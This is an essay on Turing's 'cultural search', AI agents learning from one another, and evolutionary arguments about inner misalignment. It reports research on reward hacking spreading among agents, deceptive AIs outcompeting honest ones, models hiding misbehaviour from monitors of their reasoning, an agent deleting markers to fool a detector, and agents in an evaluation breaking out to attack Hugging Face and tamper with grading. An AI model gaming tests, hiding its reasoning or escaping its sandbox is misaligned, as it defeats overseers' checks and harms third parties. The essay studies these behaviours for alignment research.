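In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue that people should not think of these models mainly as intelligent agents. They compare the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which also let people use information that others have gathered. On this view, people carry out the cultural search, and a language model is a new way to reach the results of that search.

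In *Machine culture* (2023), Levin Brinkmann and colleagues divided cultural evolution into variation, transmission and selection, and argued that machines already affect all three. Game-playing programs produce new strategies that people then learn. Chatbots pass on knowledge, and recommendation systems influence which songs, videos and ideas spread.

The recent mathematics favours the broader view. Claude absorbed other people's techniques and then supplied much of a proof that nobody had found, which is close to what Turing said a researcher does. Defenders of the narrower view can reply that Alpöge chose the approach, and that printed books also help people make discoveries. But a book does not work out the next step of an argument. The phrase "cultural technology" describes well where a model's knowledge comes from, but it does not settle whether the model can add to it, since mathematicians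 also get nearly all their techniques from other people.

The philosopher Juliet Floyd (2024) argues in *The Cultural Search* that the cultural search Turing had in mind cannot be reduced to algorithms or biological evolution. In Floyd's account, it includes the continuing conversation in which people work out concepts, values and a sense of justice, and democratic education depends on it.

Turing's paragraph contains little of this. He wrote that the community carries out the search, and he was describing how people already find techniques. Floyd instead quotes him as predicting a need for a search "involving the human community as a whole". The paragraph does not mention democracy, justice or values, and it does not set a limit on algorithms. It belongs to a report that argues that intelligent machines are possible. The word "democratic" comes from a wartime note on mathematical notation,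 in which Turing said that no democratic mathematical community would put up with a single imposed notation.

Floyd also infers that Turing did not expect machines to replace mathematicians entirely, and quotes a 1947 lecture in which Turing discussed the experts who program computers. Turing said that as soon as a technique becomes stereotyped, someone can write instructions that let the computer do it. He also warned that the experts might protect their jobs with "well-chosen gibberish". He seems to have been describing people who resist automation, which gives little support to the idea that some of their work cannot be automated.

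Floyd also relies on Turing's 1936 proof that no algorithm can settle every mathematical question of certain kinds. Turing considered this result as an objection to machine intelligence in 1950 and replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits. Floyd may still be right that people should decide questions of justice by talking to one another, but that argument cannot rest on Turing's authority.

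### Machines that learn from machines

Turing described a community of people, but researchers have also built communities of machines. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning to train agents on three tasks: inferring a hidden sequence of digits, visiting goals on a 7 × 7 grid in a hidden order, and finding short routes between cities whose positions they could not fully see.

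In one version of the experiment, each new agent practised alongside the best agent of the previous generation. The newcomer could always see its predecessor in the first trial, saw it less and less often in later trials, and had to act alone in the last. The best newcomer then became the example for the next generation. The agents had originally trained with a demonstrator that made mistakes, so they had an incentive not to copy everything.

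The experiment compared G generations of T steps each with a single agent that had the same total experience, G × T steps. The generations did better on all three tasks. They had some help, because the experimenters' program picked out the best agent for the others to watch, whereas a human learner has to work out whom to copy.

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, found the opposite with language models that could pass on only short notes. The experiment used 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. In one world, the agent has to set two dials according to two of the four lamps and press two buttons within a few moves of each other. In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left its successor a note of at most 300 characters.

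All six models learned less in the chain than as a single agent. After eight generations, the chain had reached the level the single agent reached after about four lives. The length of the notes cannot fully explain this, because the designer of each world had fitted its rules into 300 characters. Even the weakest model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with the designer's note, compared with 0.6% without it.

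Liu then gave each new agent the complete record of all earlier lives, and the loss disappeared. In another version, the players still received only 300 characters, but the writer of each note could consult the complete record. This recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest. Most of the damage therefore came from summarising earlier summaries. Some rules become apparent only after several lives, and a writer who has seen one life and one short note is unlikely to find them.

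This may partly explain why Cook and colleagues got a different result, since their newcomers watched a skilled agent instead of reading a note. People also seem to do better than Liu's models. Liu cites a 2021 experiment in which chains of people left messages about unfamiliar video games and learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives.

*GlossoGen* (2026) describes AI agents that developed new languages and could pass some of them on to newcomers. Only sufficiently strong models could invent a language, but weaker models could learn one. This is a little like Turing's wolves, because what a learner can do depends partly on what its community already has. The study also warns that people may be unable to monitor agents that use such languages.

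Agents need more than a shared world to develop a culture. In *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents built on one another's creations and set up institutions only with the right combination of scarce resources, limited abilities and lasting shared objects. Otherwise, their societies collapsed or stopped developing.

### How cheating spreads

A community can also pass on bad techniques. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to report any task they could not complete. An agent counted as cheating if it got its program past the faulty test anyway, for example by returning the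 wrong answer the test expected.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and shared a file that listed their teammates' earlier programs and whether the automatic check had accepted each one. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, when the file was still empty and there was nothing to copy, 33% of the team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when the instructions included that sentence, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

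An accepted cheat might spread because acceptance looks like permission, or because the cheat shows other agents a method that works. There is evidence for both. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so permission matters, but 68% is still high. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file cheated too.

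The habit also carried over to new work. When agents moved on to a second problem with an empty file, 70% of those that had first seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32% respectively. Short notes seem to be a poor way to pass on either bad habits or good discoveries.

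Vaid also placed one permanent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Part of that gap may arise because an agent that cheats in one round can influence its neighbours and then cheat again beside them. When honest agents posted warnings, the share after three rounds was only 12%.

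Warnings worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabelled cheat, but 82% did so after the same warning when the cheat was labelled "accepted".

The models did not all behave the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the exact percentages may not hold for other models. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

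Turing did not say how a community decides which techniques are worth keeping. In these experiments an automatic check decided, and the only way to pass it was to cheat. Vaid recommends that a system accept a program only after it has also passed hidden tests, and that honest agents be able to reverse an acceptance.

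## Evolution and culture in arguments about AI alignment

A teacher who rewards or corrects a machine must judge it mainly by its behaviour. In 1950 Turing wrote that the teacher will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. He expected this to be most true late in the machine's education. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

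The same paper describes a program that shows how little a machine's behaviour can reveal. Turing wrote it for the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. When given a sixteen-figure number, the machine returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the result for a number they had not tried.

This matters more when a search has found the machine, because a search keeps whatever scores well, whereas people who write a program by hand choose each step for a reason. Turing thought that very many forms of behaviour would satisfy a teacher. Two machines could therefore behave identically in every lesson and differently afterwards, if only one of them aims at what the teacher wanted.

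In a 1951 talk, Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. His reason was that machines would soon outstrip human powers, not his comparison with evolution. Bostrom quoted Turing's child-machine passage in *Superintelligence*. Much of the later debate about AI goals makes the same comparison with evolution without citing Turing.

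### The argument from natural selection

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the problem its standard form in 2019, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They distinguished the training process, which adjusts a system until it scores well, from the system that comes out, which may itself search for ways to reach a goal. Inner misalignment is the case in which this goal differs from the one that training scored. Human evolution is the usual example, and the argument has four steps:

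1. Natural selection favoured whatever left more copies of an organism's genes, including the copies that its relatives carry. Biologists call this measure inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The animals that resulted knew nothing about genes. They ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and in their surroundings that was enough.
3. Humans later became able to reason about reproduction, but they did not begin to pursue fitness for its own sake. They kept their appetites and invented contraception.
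4. Training also favours a system for what it does and not for why it does it. A system may therefore behave as its makers intend while it pursues something else, and the difference may show only when it has new options.

In 2022 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, added a conjecture about timing, known as the sharp left turn. He guessed that some team's AI will at some point start to generalise well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, but that the goals intended for it will not generalise to these new domains as its abilities do.

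Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect abilities to extend further than goals. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, so training corrects the belief. But a system with the wrong goal may still do everything right on its training examples, in which case nothing corrects the goal. Byrnes (2025) makes a similar point in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a long review of the debate, arguing that experiments can show that an idea is false but no comparable test can show that an outcome is bad.

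Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people now make sweeteners that supply none. The book concludes that developers cannot predict what an AI will want by looking at what they trained it to do.

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace deny that humans have strayed very far from pursuing genetic fitness, pointing out that humans are numerous and that most people still want children. Byrnes grants this, but notes that most countries now have too few births to keep their populations steady, and that people who wanted fitness itself would bid their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. Evolution has no goal, so whether the human case counts as a failure depends on which goal one ascribes to it. The example shows that a search can produce a mind that wants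 something other than what the search selected for, but not how large or harmful the difference will be in an AI.

### How far does training resemble evolution?

Unlike natural selection, developers can notice a failure, look for its cause and choose a change, as Turing's experimenter does. If inner misalignment results from selection without foresight, developers may be able to avoid it.

Byrnes answers with a story in which an intelligent designer called Ev, rather than evolution, builds humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a brain that learns, an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food, then tests groups in the Africa of the time. The tests go well. When she returns in 2025, she finds people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she designed and exploring video games indoors, although she had meant their curiosity to make them explore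 the land around them. Ev planned and tested carefully, but her tests could not include things that nobody had yet invented.

Developers have tools that Ev lacked. They can supervise a system while it works and use interpretability methods to try to read its aims from its internal workings. Byrnes accepts that supervision makes a big difference, since Ev left her humans alone for 100,000 years. But developers can select only on what they observe, and selecting on an observation can make it unreliable. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues that penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it. A tool for seeing inside a system is therefore more trustworthy when developers use it to check the system than when they train the system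 to pass the check.

Another objection is that evolution works differently from gradient descent, the method that trains nearly all current AI systems. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each of a system's parameters would affect the error, then adjusts them all together. Evolution does not adjust brains this way. A genome specifies a brain that can learn and the rewards it will learn from, and the brain acquires its knowledge during life. Training an AI is therefore more like one lifetime of learning than like evolution, and the genome is more like the developers' code.

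In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which does not mention Turing, Pope (2023) argues that if training is like a lifetime, then ancient and modern people are separate training runs. Modern people grew up with ice cream and learned to like it, rather than being trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Pope concludes that the difference in behaviour between ancient and modern people is not an example of a trained system failing in new surroundings.

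Byrnes agrees that evolution is a poor analogy for training, which is why he invented Ev. The objection weakens the evidence from human history, but inner misalignment remains possible, because learning within a lifetime does not reliably make people want whatever their brains reward. Byrnes's example is that he does not want to take cocaine, although his brain would reward it. Gradient descent also changes parameters only according to their effect on the score. If two parameter settings score equally well on every example, nothing in the score favors the one with the intended goal.

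Learning usually works faster than selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) proves this for a simple model, provided that learning is faster than a stated threshold. In that case, a population that inherits what its predecessors learned adapts faster than one that relies on selection alone, and a population whose agents also direct their own search adapts faster still. Faster adaptation helps developers who reward the right thing, but it also means a system will adapt sooner to any mistake in the reward.

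### Did culture cause the jump in human abilities?

The sharp left turn also requires a sudden gain in ability, and its supporters again point to human history. Human brains changed little while people went from stone tools to Moon landings. Pope attributes this jump to culture. In most species, each generation learns a great deal but passes on only its genes. Humans also pass on part of what they have learned, so knowledge accumulates.

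Pope estimates how much faster culture advances than genes do. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, during which natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times faster. The estimate assumes that one update in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of selection, which Pope thinks likely but does not measure.

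On this account, the jump happened because evolution had been wasting nearly all the learning that brains did. AI developers do not waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into training one large model instead of spreading it over millions of small ones and deleting each in turn. Pope concludes that AI training has already made the gain that culture gave humans, so there is no billionfold gain of this kind left to make. He still thinks that AI could advance very quickly if AI systems did AI research or collected their own training data. He considers the second riskier, because a model's values depend more on its data than on its design.

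Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, replied that many species pass on learning. Young animals imitate their parents, and beavers inherit dams. About a tenth of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex respond both when the monkey acts and when it sees another monkey do the same, which ought to make imitation easy. If carrying more learning across generations were enough, some other species should have made a leap like ours long ago. Kulveit suggests that something more specific, perhaps symbolic language, may have started human culture, and that culture then became a new search that ran across many brains. A small innovation like this could produce a sudden jump even where much information already passes between generations.

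Pope answered that the other channels are full. Beavers give each generation the same head start, while human culture keeps growing. This difference is real but describes the jump more than it explains it, because it leaves open why only humans crossed the threshold. A reader commenting on Pope's essay raised the related difficulty that farming societies brought a further leap in human abilities long after people had culture, so the gains from culture did not all come at once.

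Kulveit's objection defeats Pope's strongest claim, that evolution provides no evidence at all, which depends on an agreed explanation of the human jump in capabilities. But the objection doesn't show that AI will make a similar jump. If language was what had been missing, as it was for Turing's parrot-like wolves, then language models already have it.

Byrnes divides cultural progress into generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on them without limit. He thinks Pope's argument covers only the first. Selection can use outside evidence, such as an experiment, or a person's own sense of whether an idea is coherent. Mathematicians relied on that sense for centuries before programs could check proofs. Byrnes wrote in 2025 that public AI models did not yet have all three parts to any significant degree. A person who discovers a mistake can correct it permanently,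 whereas those models kept a correction only until the conversation ended. He added that, as far as he knew, AI had not proved any long-standing conjecture on its own.

That description is now out of date for work that a computer can check. AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine both generate programs, select among them and build on the ones they keep. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far such work can go, although a person chose the approach and Lean checked the result. Economics, law and military strategy have no equivalent of Lean, so a system working on them must rely much more on its own judgment. Byrnes expected AI to gain the full set of abilities over perhaps a couple of years, not in a single training run. Progress since then looks more gradual than sudden, because the abilities arrived first in fields with automatic checks.

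Gradual progress would give developers more chances to notice a goal going wrong, but would not prevent this. Beren Millidge argues that goals should extend further than abilities, because saying what one wants is easier than achieving it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly plague can still firmly oppose making one and teach an AI to oppose it too. Byrnes replies that this works if the AI's motivation stays the same while its ideas and options keep changing. People can help by saying what they want whenever a discovery opens new options, as long as they stay involved in the work and can understand it.

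### Models of AI evolution

In 2026 several researchers modelled the evolution of AI systems directly instead of arguing from human history. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) proves theorems about AIs that design their successors. In its model, each program is a point on an endlessly branching tree and designs its successors with fixed probabilities. People control only fitness, the computing power they give to each program's descendants. Unlike a random mutation, one design step can change everything about a program, and no lineage ever returns to an earlier design.

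Fitness can fail to rise in such a system, because a program may design a worse successor, which designs a worse one still. Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. Locked copies preserve the fitness already reached while other lineages continue to change.

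He then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving its evaluators. If programs inherit the two parts independently, both approach their maximum. For example, suppose locked honest programs have a fitness of 10 and equally capable deceptive ones have 12. If the two groups start out the same size, the deceptive programs outnumber the honest ones by about 9,100 to 1 after 50 generations.

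The theorem shows what follows if deception improves an AI's evaluation, but in real evaluations it might not. Deception could take effort away from useful work, which the model rules out by treating the two as independent. Harris suggests replacing human judgment with objective tests. This would stop rewarding AIs for deceiving people, but not for gaming a score in other ways. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine fooled an automatic detector by removing the markers from its own records, so objective tests need protection too.

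Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, uses a computer simulation instead of proofs and, like Harris, does not cite Turing. Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", each a pair of numbers, one for how good the belief looks on a test and one for how much good it really does. A deceptive belief looks good but does harm. Models that do better on the test leave more descendants.

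When how good a belief looked was unrelated to how much good it did, a quarter of beliefs were deceptive at the start and about 35% were after selection. When the two always went together, no beliefs were deceptive after selection. Even with a correlation of 0.8, where about 10% of beliefs start out deceptive, the share after selection varied from run to run.

In a more elaborate version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters, which he called benign, neutral and deceptive. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of the beliefs, 32% of the surviving beliefs were deceptive. This increase overstates the effect of selection, because the 32% includes beliefs from the neutral cluster that also look good and do slight harm.

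Eicher also tried several remedies. Better evaluators reduced the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but test scores fell. Changing the tests to target common deceptive beliefs made the models do less good overall. Only the combination of better evaluators, changing tests and mutation reduced deception and increased the good the models did while keeping their scores about the same. It reduced deception by 8.7 points. He did not test the remedies in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary. The simulation also improves its evaluators by raising the correlation between looking good and doing good, which real evaluators don't know how to do.

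In both models, selection may damage alignment. Brennan and colleagues ask whether experience can teach alignment, which brings the argument closer to Turing's cultural search. Their agent repeatedly chooses between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. All copies of the agent face the same situation at once, and only those that make the rewarded choice reproduce.

Suppose people reward the task 80% of the time and the rule 20% of the time. A copy that always chooses the task is rewarded most often, but if every copy does so, the lineage dies out the first time people reward the rule. The paper proves that a lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% obey the rule, even though each copy is then rewarded only 68% of the time.

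An agent can learn these proportions by counting which choice earned a reward in each situation. When the rewards come from people, Brennan and colleagues call this socialization. They then consider an agent that has learned to obey a rule and moves to a training environment that rewards only the task. In the simplest case, the chance that a copy breaks the rule is (1 + n)/(2 + h + n), where h is the number of earlier lessons in obeying it and n is the number of task-only lessons since.

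| Lessons in obeying the rule | Task-only lessons until half the copies break it | Task-only lessons until a first violation is likely, checking one copy each time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 100 | 100 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 37 |

A hundred times as much teaching delays the collapse of the rule a hundredfold, but delays the first violation less than tenfold. Checking more copies reveals a violation sooner, after about four lessons with 100 copies under observation instead of the 37 in the last row. An agent that gives each new lesson a fixed weight of 10% gradually forgets the old ones, and at most seven task-only lessons make half its copies break the rule, however long people taught it.

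The authors tested these predictions on small neural networks. One network learned to predict which choice people would reward and kept practising on its whole history. After about 21 task-only lessons per situation, it broke the rules 12% of the time. After only three or four such lessons, similar networks that trained only on the newest lesson broke them more than 97% of the time. This suggests mixing old lessons about conduct into later training, but the authors say their experiments do not establish how deployed language models work. Socialization teaches an agent whatever its environment rewards, including bad conduct.

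An outright ban does not weaken over time, but the agent cannot learn that the ban was a mistake. If people reward the forbidden choice in 5% of encounters, a lineage that never makes that choice lasts 20 encounters on average.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) extends this approach to the people who reward the systems. It begins with Butler's suggestion in 1863 that machines' dependence on humans would lead them to treat humans kindly. In the paper's model, helping people slows an AI lineage's growth somewhat, but it can still be an advantage if people restore helpful systems sooner after a failure that hits many copies at once. The advantage disappears if people cannot tell which systems were helpful, or if the systems learn to restore themselves. Penalties have to be strong enough to discourage selfish behaviour, but if evaluation is imperfect, very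 strong penalties favour systems that only appear to comply.

### Evidence from real systems

Real AI systems have behaved in ways that resemble these models, but their behavior is harder to explain. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents each received a cybersecurity task in an isolated environment. The agents found a software registry that all of them could reach, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that much of the activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the agents' grading system. The intended way to complete the task was closed for 30% to 40% of the targets.

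This is strong evidence that agents may break rules when an evaluation rewards only results, but weaker evidence of inner misalignment. An agent that cheats to raise its score may be pursuing exactly what its training rewarded, in which case the scoring is at fault.

A 2025 study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues comes closer. They trained models to exploit coding tests, and the models then misbehaved in unrelated safety tasks, so the training had changed more than the behaviour it scored. Even so, misbehaviour can spread to new tasks without a hidden goal. To distinguish such spread from a hidden goal, researchers would have to test whether a system keeps working towards the same outcome when its usual methods fail.

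The investigation of the OpenAI evaluation also found agents that refused to take part, held back, or helped others with no benefit to themselves. A simple drive to raise the score would not explain this. Brennan and colleagues say the observations do not establish how the agents acquired any of their behaviour.
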